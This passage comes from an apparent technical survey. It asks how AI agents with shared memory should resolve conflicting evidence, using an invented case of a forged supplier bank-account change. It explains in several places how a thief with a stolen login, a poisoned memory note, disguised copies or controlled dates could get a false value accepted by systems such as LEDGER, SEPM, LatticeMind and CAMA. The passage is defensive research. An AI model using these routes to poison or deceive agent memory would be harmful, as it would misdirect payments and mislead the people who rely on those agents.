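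The deletion stopped 130 of 131 successful attacks and changed none of 348 ordinary choices. AttriGuard, a published defence that tests whether a piece of text improperly caused an action, stopped only 7 of the same attacks. Labelling each description with its publisher's name stopped none of 72 attacks, because the models repeated the label and still reasoned from the claim. The deletion was less effective across 13 other models, where 10.3% of successful attacks still worked after it. The researchers had to write the false claims themselves, since proving that a real publisher had lied would require knowing the truth about its competitor.

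The rule gives mixed results for Harrow.

| Speaker | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow | "Our account is 9915" | Admitted |
| A rival supplier | "Harrow has closed account 2207" | Rejected |
| Harrow's bank, if the buyer lists it as an authority on accounts | "Account 2207 is closed" | Admitted |
| A thief with Harrow's login | "Our account is 9915" | Admitted |

The thief passes because the software registers the claim as Harrow speaking about Harrow. Even in the package catalogues, the rule can't stop a publisher from lying about its own product. It also rejects true warnings from outsiders. For example, it would delete a security researcher's warning about a dangerous package unless the platform had listed that researcher as an authority on security.

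Finding the subject is the weakest part of the method. The program matches names, and it raised a flag where nobody had made a claim because the package name "@size-limit/file" contains the word "limit". Two of the five flags on ordinary packages from npm, a large JavaScript catalogue, were false matches of this kind. The program can also miss a claim about a project that is available in two catalogues under different names, because there is no single name to match. In the buyer's system, a search for "Harrow" would also find Harrow Logistics, and it could miss a letter that gave only Harrow's company number.

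Individual verdicts also depend on the model that extracts the claims. Two models checked 600 ordinary pairs, 318 of npm packages and 282 of Amazon product listings. They flagged similar shares, 1.0% and 0.7%, but agreed on only two of the eight pairs that either flagged.

### When an agent merges two identities

An agent may merge the records of a company that appears under several names. Suppose it suspects that Harrow and Harrow Logistics are the same firm. It searches for both names together, finds pages that mention both and takes them as confirmation. But the agent's guess determined the search, so the results were likely to look consistent with it. Beránek (2026) calls this loop "apparent verification" in *Constraining the Commit Boundary*. A wrong merge would do lasting harm because the software would from then on treat Harrow Logistics' bank account as Harrow's.

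Under the proposal, the agent can use unverified pages to plan its next search. Before it merges the two records, a separate check must approve evidence for the specific claim that both describe the same company. A matching company number in an official register might meet that standard, but a shared address would not. Unverified evidence can still delay a merge if it reveals a conflict.

A supervising program checks the proposed merge, then checks the result before saving it. It also confirms that neither the records nor the rules have changed in the meantime. If evidence is missing or a conflict remains, the program holds the merge.

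This design has not been implemented or tested. Beránek also says its guarantee holds only if the rules are sound and the evidence is correctly approved. If the check wrongly approves a page that confuses the two firms, the supervisor will allow the merge.

### A valid ledger bound to the wrong Harrow

The same dependence affects every binding that starts with enrolment. In Vouchsafe, the label isn't part of the hash, so anyone can attach "harrow" to their own key. Suppose Harrow decides to sign its notices, but a thief sends the buyer a key with that label first. A clerk enrols the key as Harrow's and authorises it for bank details. The thief then uses it to sign "Our account is 9915".

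The signature matches the key, and the key matches the hash in the identity. The statement comes from a party the buyer trusts on bank details. The standing rule admits the statement because the enrolled speaker and the subject are both Harrow. The ledger stores it in an intact chain, and an auditor who repeats all these checks a year later gets the same results.

Kuri accepts that if the buyer chooses the wrong trusted parties, the program will compute the wrong answer even if it runs correctly. More signatures from the same key won't expose the error, since each one relies on the clerk's original decision. The clerk could have caught the error at enrolment by phoning Harrow on the number the buyer already had and comparing the key's hash character by character.

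## Building the support graph and counting independent origins

Each ledger entry now has a speaker and a subject. To compare the two account numbers, the software also needs a record of which entries support each number, which entries repeat others, and who could have altered each entry. A support graph holds these relations.

### Drawing the Harrow graph

The software can build the graph in five steps:

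1. It adds a node for each entry: the vendor record, the email, the invoice, the web page and the memory note.
2. It adds a node for each distinct claim. The five entries contain only two claims about the account, "Harrow's account is 2207" and "Harrow's account is 9915".
3. It draws a "supports" link from each entry to the claim it contains.
4. It draws a "derives from" link from each entry to any earlier entry it came from.
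5. It draws a "contradicts" link between claims that can't both be true.

It then notes which control domains could alter each entry.

| Entry | Supports | Derives from | Control domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor record | 2207 | No earlier entry | Vendor database |
| Email | 9915 | No earlier entry | Harrow's login |
| Invoice | 9915 | Email | Harrow's login |
| Web page | 9915 | No earlier entry | Harrow's login |
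| Memory note | 9915 | Email | Harrow's login, agent's memory store |

A "contradicts" link between the two claims is correct only if Harrow takes payments into one account at a time and both claims are about the same date. Otherwise both claims could be true, since a supplier can have two accounts, or use 2207 until September and 9915 from October.

*Axient* (Nechepurenko, 2026) sets out rules for a similar graph of evidence about financial software. Every derived item must list all the parents it relies on, every link must have a type, and no chain of derivations may lead back to its starting point. Without the last rule, the agent could write a summary from its memory note and later cite the summary as the source of the note. Each would then seem to have support even if nobody had sent the email.

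Judged by the links alone, the email and the web page count as separate origins. Only the last column of the table connects them, and the software can't fill in that column from the ledger, so someone at the buyer has to find out which systems Harrow's login controls.

### Withdrawing an item and everything that rests on it

Suppose the buyer learns that someone forged the email. Deleting the email isn't enough, because the memory note would remain.

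Truth maintenance systems solve this problem for programs that reason from assumptions. Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, described a program that records the justifications for each belief. When someone retracts a hypothesis, the program can find the beliefs that depend on it and update only those. In the version Doyle published in 1979, a belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications still holds, and "out" otherwise. For Harrow, the program would work like this:

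1. It marks the email out.
2. The invoice and the memory note have no justification except the email, so it marks them out as well.
3. The claim for 9915 had four supporting entries and has lost three. The web page is still in, so the claim stays in.

"Out" means unsupported, not false. The program keeps the links, so it can restore the invoice and the note without rereading anything if the email proves genuine.

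Step 3 gives the wrong result if the forger used Harrow's login, because the web page is then as suspect as the email. The buyer should have withdrawn something more basic, the assumption that Harrow controls its login. The method that de Kleer (1986) introduced in *An Assumption-Based TMS* suits this case better. It labels every belief with the smallest sets of assumptions that are enough to support it. The Harrow case needs four assumptions:

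- L: Harrow controls its login and gives its account number correctly.
- M: Nobody has altered the agent's memory.
- V: The vendor record was right on the day of the telephone call.
- T: Harrow has not changed accounts since that call.

The email, the invoice and the web page each support 9915 if L holds. The memory note needs both L and M. Because L is enough by itself, the program discards the larger set, and the label for 9915 is {L}. The label for 2207 is {V, T}. Since the two claims contradict each other, L, V and T can't all be true. The conflict between five documents therefore has three possible explanations: something is wrong at Harrow's end, the vendor record was never right, or Harrow has changed banks. If someone proves that a thief has the login, the program withdraws L, and 9915 loses all its support.

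### The cost of false independence

Probability theory shows how much repeated evidence can skew a decision. An item's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the item is if a claim is true than if it is false. In an invented example, each item that gives 9915 has a ratio of 3 in favour of 9915, the vendor record has a ratio of 10 in favour of 2207, and the odds start even.

| What the agent counts | Evidence for 9915 | Evidence for 2207 | Result |
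|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (4) | 3⁴ = 81 | 10 | 9915 favoured by 8.1 to 1 |
| Origins (2) | 3² = 9 | 10 | 2207 favoured by 1.1 to 1 |
| Control domains (1) | 3 | 10 | 2207 favoured by 3.3 to 1 |

The evidence is the same in every row, but the verdict reverses. Multiplying ratios is correct only when the items are independent once the truth of the claim is fixed. The general rule for two items is:

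ratio(A and B) = ratio(A) × ratio(B, given A)

Once the agent has read the email, it will write the same note whether or not 9915 is genuine. The note's likelihood ratio, given the email, is therefore 1, so the note adds no evidence about 9915. Nechepurenko proves a similar result for seven records with identical fingerprints. If a program copied one value into all seven, they would match whether the system under test had worked, failed or never run.

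A thief who had only faked the sender's address couldn't have edited the web page, so finding 9915 there makes that kind of fraud less likely. But a thief with the login probably would have edited it. The page's ratio, given the email, could be somewhat above 1, but it would have to exceed 3.3 to make 9915 the most likely number again. Setting the ratio to 1, which gives the page no weight, is the cautious choice when a stolen login is the main worry.

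Some systems build the independence assumption into their formulas. In the network that Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) describe in *NostrAgent*, agents publish signed statements that another agent is competent at a task, each with a weight between 0 and 1. To decide how far to trust a stranger, a program follows these statements outwards from parties its operator already trusts and combines every path it finds:

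trust = 1 − Π (1 − dⁿ × w₁ × … × wₙ)

Here n is the number of links in a path, the w's are the links' weights, and d is a discount for each link, normally 0.5. The symbol Π means multiplying together the bracketed terms, one for each path. Like TruthFinder's formula for a claim's confidence, this "noisy-OR" formula is correct only if the paths succeed or fail independently.

Suppose the buyer's agent trusts a trade association, the association vouches for several members, and each member vouches for Harrow's payment agent. If all weights are 1, each path has a value of 0.5³ = 0.125, but every path starts with the same link to the association.

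| Members who vouch for Harrow's agent | Trust by the formula | Trust if the shared link counts once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

If the link to the association is only 50% reliable, trust should not rise above 0.5 however many members are counted, but the formula can bring it almost to 1. Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that shared links always bias the score upwards, and they calculate a maximum error of 1/16 for two two-link paths with one link in common. But that limit applies only to a single pair, and the error grows as more paths share the link. They have not measured the typical error.

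### Counting control domains

Pandey and colleagues count the compromises that could explain the evidence instead of counting items. They start with each item's dependency set, which contains every control domain that could remove or alter the item by itself. The corruption-distinct count, m, is the size of the smallest set of domains that includes at least one member of every dependency set:

m = min |X| such that X ∩ D(i) ≠ ∅ for every item i

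D(i) is the dependency set of item i, and X is a candidate set of compromised domains. Mathematicians call the smallest such X a minimum hitting set. The four items that support 9915 have these dependency sets:

- email: {Harrow's login}
- invoice: {Harrow's login}
- web page: {Harrow's login}
- memory note: {Harrow's login, agent's memory store}

Harrow's login is in all four sets, so m = 1. One stolen login could have produced all the support for 9915.

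Suppose the bank confirms from its own records that account 9915 belongs to Harrow. That adds a fifth item with the dependency set {bank}. No single dependency now appears in every set, but every set contains the login or the bank, so m = 2. A thief would have to deceive or compromise the bank as well. This works only if the bank's answer doesn't depend on Harrow's login. If the buyer got the answer through a customer portal that the same login opens, the dependency set would be {bank, Harrow's login}, and m would still be 1.

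The dependency sets serve the same purpose as the sets of assumptions in de Kleer's labels. In both cases, the count is the smallest number of dependencies or assumptions that must fail before the claim has no support.

The number of independent origins is less obvious when sources copy from each other in different ways. In this invented example, four authorities list the same company as sanctioned.

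| Listing | Basis | Dependency set |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Its own decision | {UN} |
| Country A | Copies the UN list | {A, UN} |
| Country B | Copies the UN list | {B, UN} |
| Country C | Its own investigation | {C} |

Four authorities appear, but the UN and Country C together touch every set, so m = 2.

Finding the smallest set can take very long when there are many domains, because no known method is fast in every case. Pandey and colleagues expect real cases to be small. Their program first picks every domain that is the only one behind some item, then removes the items those domains cover. It solves the rest exactly if at most 22 domains remain, and otherwise uses a quick approximation. Any error in the approximation makes the set too large, which would make the evidence look more independent than it is, so Pandey and colleagues say that a system in real use needs an exact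 count or an underestimate.

### Where the dependency sets come from

Someone has to supply the dependency sets, and an organisation can do that most easily for its own equipment. *Failure-Resilient and Verifiable Distributed Approximate Nearest-Neighbor Retrieval* (Al-Mamun, 2026) considers a database with several copies of each part on different machines. The system labels a search result "unverified" unless enough copies respond, their responses agree closely, and the machines belong to enough separate failure domains, such as different data centres. A machine's distinct identity doesn't count as evidence of independence. The operator knows which machines share a data centre because it set them up, whereas the buyer knows little about how Harrow runs its systems.

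For public records, Pandey and colleagues suggest mapping issuers to control domains by hand and reviewing the map every quarter. They would put all items of unknown provenance into one shared "unknown" domain, so an attacker who hides the origins of ten documents gains one supporter instead of ten. They argue that missing information can then cause missed decisions but never reduces safety.

That seems too optimistic. If the thief also posts 9915 on an anonymous forum, the post is assigned to the unknown domain and the email to Harrow's login, so m rises from 1 to 2 even though one person wrote both. A stricter rule would give items of unknown provenance no vote.

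The agent's own model is another shared dependency, because it reads every document. If it systematically misreads account numbers, it can create agreement among otherwise separate sources. The guarantee in Pandey and colleagues therefore assumes that the model reads honest sources correctly.

### Why counting origins is too generous

A program that counts origins would merge the invoice and the memory note with the email but still count the email and the web page separately. The thief could easily add more origins, for example by sending a new letter from "Harrow's finance director" and publishing a notice in the site's news section, because neither text copies another.

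Pandey and colleagues simulated this attack. One compromised source issued one or two false records and copies of them, while the other sources issued true records. The program could either accept a value or hold the action, and the researchers varied only what it counted.

| Sources in total | False originals | Counting every record | Counting origins | Counting control domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
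| 2 | 1 | Accepts the false value | Holds | Holds |
| 2 | 2 | Accepts the false value | Accepts the false value | Holds |
| 3 | 1 | Holds | Accepts the true value | Accepts the true value |
| 3 | 2 | Holds | Holds | Accepts the true value |

Counting origins stops copies of a record from adding support, but a compromised source can still write a second original record, which is enough to get a false value accepted or a true one blocked. If the program counts domains instead, that source gets one vote no matter what it writes. The program must then know which domain produced each record, so the count depends on the identity checks that bind records to their makers.

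Even separate domains may be separate in only some respects. Nechepurenko distinguishes different files, different code, separately running programs, separate checking processes and separate operators, and notes that none of these implies the next. Two programs that check Harrow's website from different machines are separate processes, but if the buyer runs both, they don't have separate operators. Whoever runs them, both programs read a page that anyone with Harrow's login can change. Nechepurenko proposes a check for several independent roots but doesn't evaluate it.

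### How often real evidence is independent

Counting independent domains is useful only if important facts often have more than one. Pandey and colleagues measured how often they do in two collections of public records.

OpenSanctions, a database that combines official sanctions lists, contains 70,966 entities with at least one authority behind their listing. The researchers counted the authorities in two ways, first treating every dataset as separate and then merging datasets from the same jurisdiction or body.

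| Domains behind an entity's listing | Every dataset separate | Related datasets merged |
|---|---|---|
| One | 62.5% | 74.6% |
| Two or more | 37.5% | 25.4% |
| Three or more | 22.7% | 14.9% |
| Four or more | 14.5% | 11.7% |

Three quarters of the entities depend on a single domain once related datasets are merged. The merged counts are still upper bounds on the number of independent origins, because governments coordinate their sanctions and often use the same underlying information. Finding the true count would require comparing the legal basis of each listing. The 14.9% figure also doesn't estimate how often a payment would have three independent sources, since a sanctions listing is public and a supplier's bank account usually isn't.

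The other collection consists of 450 software packages from npm, drawn from everything that twenty widely used packages depend on. The fact in question is which source-code repository a package comes from. It can have three witnesses:

- the repository address in the npm registry
- a signed record of how a program built the package
- a statement in the repository itself that it produces the package

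About 16% of the packages seemed to have all three witnesses. In every case, though, GitHub's build service had produced the signed record and GitHub also hosted the repository, so someone who took over the repository could forge both. When the researchers counted the two as one domain, about 90% of the well-documented packages had exactly two domains and none had three. On PyPI, the main Python package catalogue, 32% of 300 packages seemed to have three witnesses, but again none had three after the merge.

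These counts are upper bounds too. GitHub has owned the npm registry since 2020, so an attacker with deep enough access to the company might control both remaining domains. Whether two domains are separate depends on which attacker the buyer has in mind.

Two domains are still much better than one. When the researchers simulated a registry that pointed to a malicious repository, disagreement between the registry and the second witness exposed the change for every package that had a second witness. A program that relied on the registry alone accepted the malicious repository every time.

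The researchers also considered using a repository's reputation as an extra signal. Of 307 repositories, 74% were at least two years old and had at least three contributors and 50 stars, which an attacker can't easily reproduce on a new account. But reputation shows that a repository is well established, not that a particular package came from it, so they don't count it as a witness.

### Do models notice repetition by themselves?

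If models could recognise repeated evidence, the software might not need to count anything. *GraphEcho* tests whether they can, using 800 claims about invented things so that models can't answer from prior knowledge. The evidence for a claim reaches the model along paths in a graph, for example from a study through a table to the claim. The experiments vary the number of paths and the number of studies separately and keep the wording the same. The results table gives each model's average confidence across 200 of the claims.

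| Model | One study, one path | One study, five paths | Five studies, five paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.2% | 71.7% | 79.6% |

A model that counted origins would be equally confident in the first two cases and more confident in the last. None of the four models does this. Qwen3-4B gains 7.5 points from repetition and only 0.4 more from four real additional studies. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini respond to new studies, but repetition makes them less confident, which isn't justified either.

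The effect also depends on the form of the question. In another test, one study supported a claim and one opposed it. When the researchers added four more paths to the supporting study, Qwen3-1.7B, which repetition had not affected before, labeled the claim "supported" 69.4 percentage points more often. The other three models' verdicts hardly changed.

Repetition had a more consistent effect on how the models explored the graph than on their accuracy. When they could choose their own path, with six moves each, extra paths to the same study increased the share of moves spent on repeat visits in all four models, by 5.8 to 38.8 points. Accuracy changed in both directions, from a fall of 61.9 points in GPT-5-mini to a rise of 30.3 points in Qwen3-8B.

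The researchers then tried several remedies on Qwen3-4B.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts | Moves that repeated a source | Available sources reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the source of each item | 43.1% | 40.5% | 90.2% |
| Add identifiers for each origin | 42.5% | 42.0% | 87.7% |
| Also tell the model to count origins | 42.1% | 41.7% | 86.9% |
| Have a program group repeated paths first | 83.3% | 0% | 95.9% |
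| Train the model to avoid repeats | 87.1% | 4.2% | 80.5% |

Labels and instructions made no clear difference. Grouping the repeated paths before the model saw them nearly doubled accuracy without any training. Training gave slightly higher accuracy than grouping, but partly because the model stopped early. After training, it made about two of its six moves, and when six sources were available it reached only about a third of them, down from more than four fifths.

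Training also lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 points on 188 real scientific claims from SciFact, a collection of claims and research abstracts, even though the model repeated itself far less. Simple grouping did 13.3 points worse there than the trained model, so neither remedy was better everywhere. Each SciFact test used only one document, so these results don't show whether the trained model would miss sources in real research.

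Stopping early is hard to avoid because an incomplete search can look complete. An agent that has found one study for a claim and one against it might have seen all the evidence, or it might have missed four more supporting studies. Like the readiness rule of Ma and colleagues, a count of domains leaves out any source the agent never consulted.

### Finding copies that nobody recorded

So far, the graph has depended on recorded derivations. But one trade directory might copy 9915 from another without any record of it. In 2009, Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava proposed inferring such copying from shared errors. Two accurate sources will agree on most true values whether or not one copied the other, but independent sources seldom make the same mistake because there are many ways to be wrong.

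A simplified version of their model shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose each directory gets 10% of its entries wrong, each entry has nine equally likely wrong values, and a copier copies 80% of its entries and researches the rest.

| What the two directories do on one entry | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Ratio in favour of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same true value | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.09 |
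| Give the same false value | 0.0011 | 0.080 | 72 |
| Give different values | 0.19 | 0.038 | 0.2 |

Twenty shared true values multiply the odds of copying by about 5.5, while a single shared error multiplies them by 72. Each disagreement divides the odds by five, so a few disagreements can outweigh one shared error.

The method needs many entries in common and some idea of which ones are wrong. Because the truth is usually unknown, the full algorithm alternates between estimating the true values and estimating who copied whom. That helps little with one disputed account number. Matching documents almost certainly have a common source if 9915 is false, but their agreement is very weak evidence of copying if it is true, so the test is usable only if the agent already has the correct number. Incidental mistakes are more helpful. If Harrow's email and web page misspell the bank's name in the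 same way, they probably come from one text, though a careful thief could correct the spelling.

A newer approach trains a model to estimate which items share a source. *Beyond Memory Majority* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to notes that several agents write into a shared memory. Its system, CAMA, assigns each note to a small number of hidden sources, called slots, and can split a note between slots when the source is uncertain. Recorded derivations influence the assignment but don't determine it. The table uses invented figures to show how CAMA might assign the Harrow items.

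| Item | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Invoice | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Memory note | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Web page | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Vendor record | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Highest value in the slot | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

CAMA takes the highest value in each slot, so three notes in one slot count no more than one. It divides these values by their total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, then computes the effective number of sources:

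N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

The shares here are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.21, which gives N = 2.8, so the five items count as fewer than three sources. N is fractional because it is uncertain whether the web page is separate. If the system had placed the page firmly in slot 1, N would be close to 2.

When the evidence seems thin, CAMA can search again with different words or follow a recorded link from a note to its parent. Finding that two notes have the same parent can lower N. CAMA stops when it has enough effective sources and one answer is clearly ahead, or after three such steps.

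The researchers added paraphrases and summaries of existing notes to memory benchmarks, then tested CAMA on them. These results are for one of those benchmarks, MemoryAgentBench, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the underlying model.

| Method | Right answer found when copies outnumbered it | Sensitivity to added copies (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 33.5% | 44.8 |
| MADAM-RAG, the best earlier method tested | 60.7% | 15.3 |
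| CAMA without grouping by source | 48.2% | 32.7 |
| CAMA without recorded derivations | 63.4% | 13.8 |
| CAMA | 71.2% | 7.8 |

Grouping by source accounts for much of the gain, and recorded derivations add to it. CAMA still gave a wrong answer in more than a quarter of the cases where copies outnumbered the truth. It also averaged 4.2 model calls per question, compared with one for giving the retrieved notes directly to the model.

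The copies in this test were undisguised paraphrases and summaries. A thief could gain extra votes by varying the style and details of each message so that CAMA placed them in separate slots. That error would make false support look independent, which is more dangerous than wrongly merging two honest sources. For payments, the software could use inferred copying to merge items that the ledger keeps apart, but never to separate items that the ledger records as copies or as products of the same login.

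## Settling conflicts by rank, recency and weight, or leaving them open

The Harrow graph now has two account numbers and a link that marks them as contradictory. The software can take the number from the highest-ranked source, take the latest claim, combine the evidence into a score, or pass both numbers on unresolved. These methods can give different answers. Before using any of them, the software must establish that the two claims really conflict.

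### What counts as a conflict

Two claims conflict if they give different values for the same attribute of the same subject at the same time. In *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026) built a program that looks for such pairs. It groups stored claims by subject and attribute, and a group with at least two values is a possible conflict.

Many of these groups are harmless, because some attributes have several correct values. A supplier has many delivery dates but usually one account for payments. The program therefore calculates how close each attribute comes to having one value per subject:

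functionality = number of subjects / number of distinct subject–value pairs

If 40 suppliers have 40 accounts and 400 delivery dates between them, functionality is 1 for accounts and 0.1 for delivery dates. The program reports conflicts only for attributes it classes as single-valued. It calculates functionality from the original material alone, so an attacker can't add dozens of accounts to make several accounts per supplier look normal.

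The program also merges values whose word overlap scores at least 0.5. That works for "New York" and "New York City", but it is dangerous for identifiers such as account numbers, which need an exact comparison. If the program stored "account 2207" and "account 9915", half the words would match, so it would merge the two values and miss the conflict.

Sources can appear to conflict when they describe different attributes. *ArbGraph* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the United States' relationship to the East Asia Summit. One document stated that the country joined in 2011, and another that the president skipped a meeting in 2017. Both were right, because membership and attendance are separate attributes, but an ordinary retrieval system concluded that the United States was not a member.

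A change over time can also look like a conflict, for example if Harrow used 2207 until September and 9915 from October. *LEDGER* stores a validity interval for each value, so the agent can answer 9915 for today and 2207 for a payment made in August. In the paper's tests, LEDGER correctly answered 69 of 93 questions about earlier dates, compared with 27 for Mem0, a memory product that overwrites a value when it changes.

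LEDGER starts each period when someone reports the change, which may be later than the change itself. If Harrow confirms by telephone on 5 October that it moved on 1 October, LEDGER records 2207 as valid until 5 October. An auditor who relied on that record would wrongly conclude that a payment to 2207 on 3 October went to an open account.

A forged change of account looks the same as a real one, so a program that attributes the disagreement to a change over time already treats the newer claim as true.

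### Ranking sources with fixed rules

LEDGER was designed for coding agents, which need to remember facts such as which database a service uses. A language model extracts claims from each session, and a program gives each claim a trust level according to the kind of source.

| Source | Trust level |
|---|---|
| User's message, tool result or code change | 3 |
| Document | 2 |
| Agent's own message or tool call | 1 |

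The program then applies one of five rules:

- **Introduce:** if there is no current value and the source has level 2 or 3, the claim becomes the current value.
- **Hold:** if there is no current value and the source has level 1, the program keeps the claim as unconfirmed. The claim becomes current if a trusted source later repeats it, and disputed if a trusted source gives a different value.
- **Restate:** if the claim matches the current value, the program adds the source to that value's history and keeps the higher of the two trust levels.
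- **Supersede:** if the claim differs and its source is at least as trusted as the current value, the claim replaces that value. The old value stays available for questions about the past.
- **Dispute:** if the claim differs and its source is less trusted, the program keeps it for auditors but never shows it to the agent.

Here is how the rules would treat the Harrow inputs if the agent looked up the vendor record first and fetched the web page last.

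| Input | Trust level | Account | Rule | Current value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup in the vendor database | 3 | 2207 | Introduce | 2207 |
| Email | 2 | 9915 | Dispute | 2207 |
| Invoice | 2 | 9915 | Dispute | 2207 |
| Memory note | 1 | 9915 | Dispute | 2207 |
| Second lookup in the vendor database | 3 | 2207 | Restate | 2207 |
| Web page fetched by a tool | 3 | 9915 | Supersede | 9915 |

The rules resist the email but accept the same number from the website, because a fetched page counts as a tool result. In a coding project, tool results are usually direct observations, such as a log of a database migration. A web page is only somebody's statement, so a payment system should class it as a document. The designers acknowledge that a wrong tool result can override the user, and that a correct new document can't override an older statement from the user.

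New suppliers are at greater risk because the buyer has no record to protect. A forged email could introduce 9915 at level 2. The website would then repeat the number, raising it to level 3, even though both claims come from one login. In testing, holding first claims from documents as well lost nine correct answers and fixed none. A payment agent should probably hold them anyway, since the first document about a new supplier may be the forgery.

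Before applying any rule, the program checks that the claimed value appears in the text the model cites. This catches account numbers the model invented. It doesn't catch a misread negation, because "We no longer use 2207" also contains 2207.

The designers compared LEDGER with giving the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, the entire history for every question.

| Test | LEDGER | Entire history |
|---|---|---|
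| Coding questions used during development | 90.9% | 82.1% |
| New coding questions | 88.2% | 83.3% |
| Development questions where a less trusted source contradicted the user | 62 of 67 | 31 of 67 |
| Development questions about an earlier date | 69 of 93 | 74 of 93 |
| Questions on long chats, from LongMemEval | 41.0% | 74.8% |

LEDGER's advantage is clearest on questions with an untrustworthy contradiction, which it was built to handle. On simulated projects lasting 540 days, the accuracy of a model given the entire history fell from 89.4% to 70.5%, while LEDGER's stayed between 85.0% and 93.3%. LEDGER did badly on long chats because it stores only facts with one current value and never takes a fact from the agent's own statements. A version that also searched the original conversation matched the 74.8% while giving the model about 1% of the text.

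The coding tests don't show that the trust order is correct. The designers wrote both the system and the test projects, and in those projects only documents and the agent contradict the truth. They also didn't test other trust orders. Most of LEDGER's 47 errors on the development questions arose because the model failed to link a question to the right fact or had missed the statement that introduced that fact. None came from applying a rule incorrectly.

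### When the latest claim breaks the tie

LEDGER's supersede rule contains a hidden preference for recent claims, since a newer source wins whenever the two trust levels are equal. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SEPM*, limit that preference. Their system gives a team of agents a shared memory, and it settles conflicts in four steps:

1. It ignores evidence with a confidence below 0.70.
2. It keeps only the highest remaining tier. The order is official state, tool observation, verified file or other product of the work, and agent's inference.
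3. If the evidence in that tier agrees, it accepts the value.
4. If one source has contradicted itself, it takes that source's latest statement. If different sources disagree, it asks for a new observation.

A newer claim from a different source therefore can't override an older one just because it is newer. A thief could still exploit the exception for a single source. If Harrow's website listed 2207 last month and lists 9915 today, the program takes 9915 as the website's current claim.

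The confidence threshold can also hide a conflict. Suppose the vendor record counts as official state, but the buyer gives it a confidence of 0.65 because it is several years old. Step 1 removes the record. The web page, with a confidence of 0.90, is then the only source in the highest remaining tier, so the program accepts 9915 without detecting a conflict.

The new observation also has to come from a third source, such as the telephone call, because rechecking Harrow's page and the vendor database would only produce the same two numbers.

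*LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the strength of the evidence first. If the strengths are equal, the later claim wins, and if the dates don't decide it either, a language model chooses. The losing claim stays in memory, labelled "contested". The weights, designed for software projects, are 60 for a code change, 45 for an observed configuration, 40 for observed behaviour, 12 for a person's note and 4 for an observation known to be out of date. Evidence tied to a recorded code change gets another 40. A person's note with that bonus scores 52, so anyone who can record changes can make a note outrank an observed configuration that lacks the bonus.

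The three systems' results for the vendor record and a newer, forged web page depend on how the buyer classifies the two items.

| Rule | Classification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Latest claim wins | None needed | 9915 |
| LEDGER | Record level 3, page level 2 | 2207 |
| LEDGER | Both level 3 | 9915 |
| SEPM | Record official state, page tool observation | 2207 |
| SEPM | Both tool observations | New observation needed |
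| LatticeMind | Record 45, page 40 | 2207 |
| LatticeMind | Both human notes, 12 | 9915 |

The program accepts the forgery wherever it treats the sources as equals and prefers the later date. Khan and colleagues assume that an attacker controls the dates on its own entries, which makes a tie-break by date especially easy to exploit. But if Harrow really has changed banks, the rows that end in 2207 are wrong.

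There is little direct evidence on how well these sequences work. SEPM improved task scores on three benchmarks, but Liu and colleagues didn't test its conflict rule separately from its checks on goals and plans. Zhou and colleagues tested their sequence on invented software histories, where it scored 0.83, compared with 0.70 for a summary that a model updated after each session. On replays of real changes to the Codex code repository, it scored 0.51, while a model that summarised everything at once scored 0.61.

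LatticeMind got its best result when a model compared the claims without the fixed sequence. That model judged them partly by their citations, signs of recency and descriptions of their own origin. On 75 questions from ConflictBank, a collection of contradictory evidence, LatticeMind answered 97% correctly, while one model that read all the evidence answered 63% correctly. A forger can write all of the cues it used, so the 97% is weak evidence that LatticeMind would resist a deliberate attack.

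### Weighing claims against each other

Ranking compares one source with another. ArbGraph instead gives every claim a credibility score and adjusts the scores over several rounds. Niu and colleagues designed it for long answers based on several retrieved documents. It works like this:

1. A model splits the documents into single claims. The program merges claims that mean the same thing and drops those unrelated to the question.
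2. A model labels pairs of similar claims as supporting, contradicting or neutral.
3. The program finds contradicting pairs in which both claims have a credibility above 0.3, and picks the three most intense.
4. For each pair, a model reads both claims and the claims that support them. It picks a winner or declines to decide.
5. The program raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the claims with a credibility of at least 0.3.

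Intensity is highest when two claims are both credible and close together:

I = (p₁ + p₂) / (1 + |p₁ − p₂|)

A conflict between two claims at 0.9 has an intensity of 1.8, while a conflict between a claim at 0.9 and one at 0.5 has an intensity of 1.0. The program therefore focuses on conflicts between strong, closely matched claims.

Each win adds 0.8 to the log-odds of a claim's score p, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and each loss subtracts 0.8. Suppose both Harrow claims start at a score of 0.5 and the model picks 2207 in every round.

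| Round | Credibility of 2207 | Credibility of 9915 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

One loss isn't enough to remove 9915, because 0.31 is still above the threshold. If it had started at 0.9, the program would have removed it only after four losses.

Niu and colleagues describe this as passing credibility through the graph, but the scores change only when two claims contradict each other. Support links give the deciding model more to read but don't raise a score by themselves. A false claim keeps its starting credibility if no other claim contradicts it. If the deciding model doesn't decide between two contradictory claims, both can remain above 0.3, and the program passes both to the model that writes the answer.

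ArbGraph did better than the other methods in the tests, which used small models from the Qwen and Llama families.

| Measure | Model | Ordinary retrieval | Best other method | ArbGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference facts included in the answer | Qwen3-4B | 63.5% | 79.2% | 83.3% |
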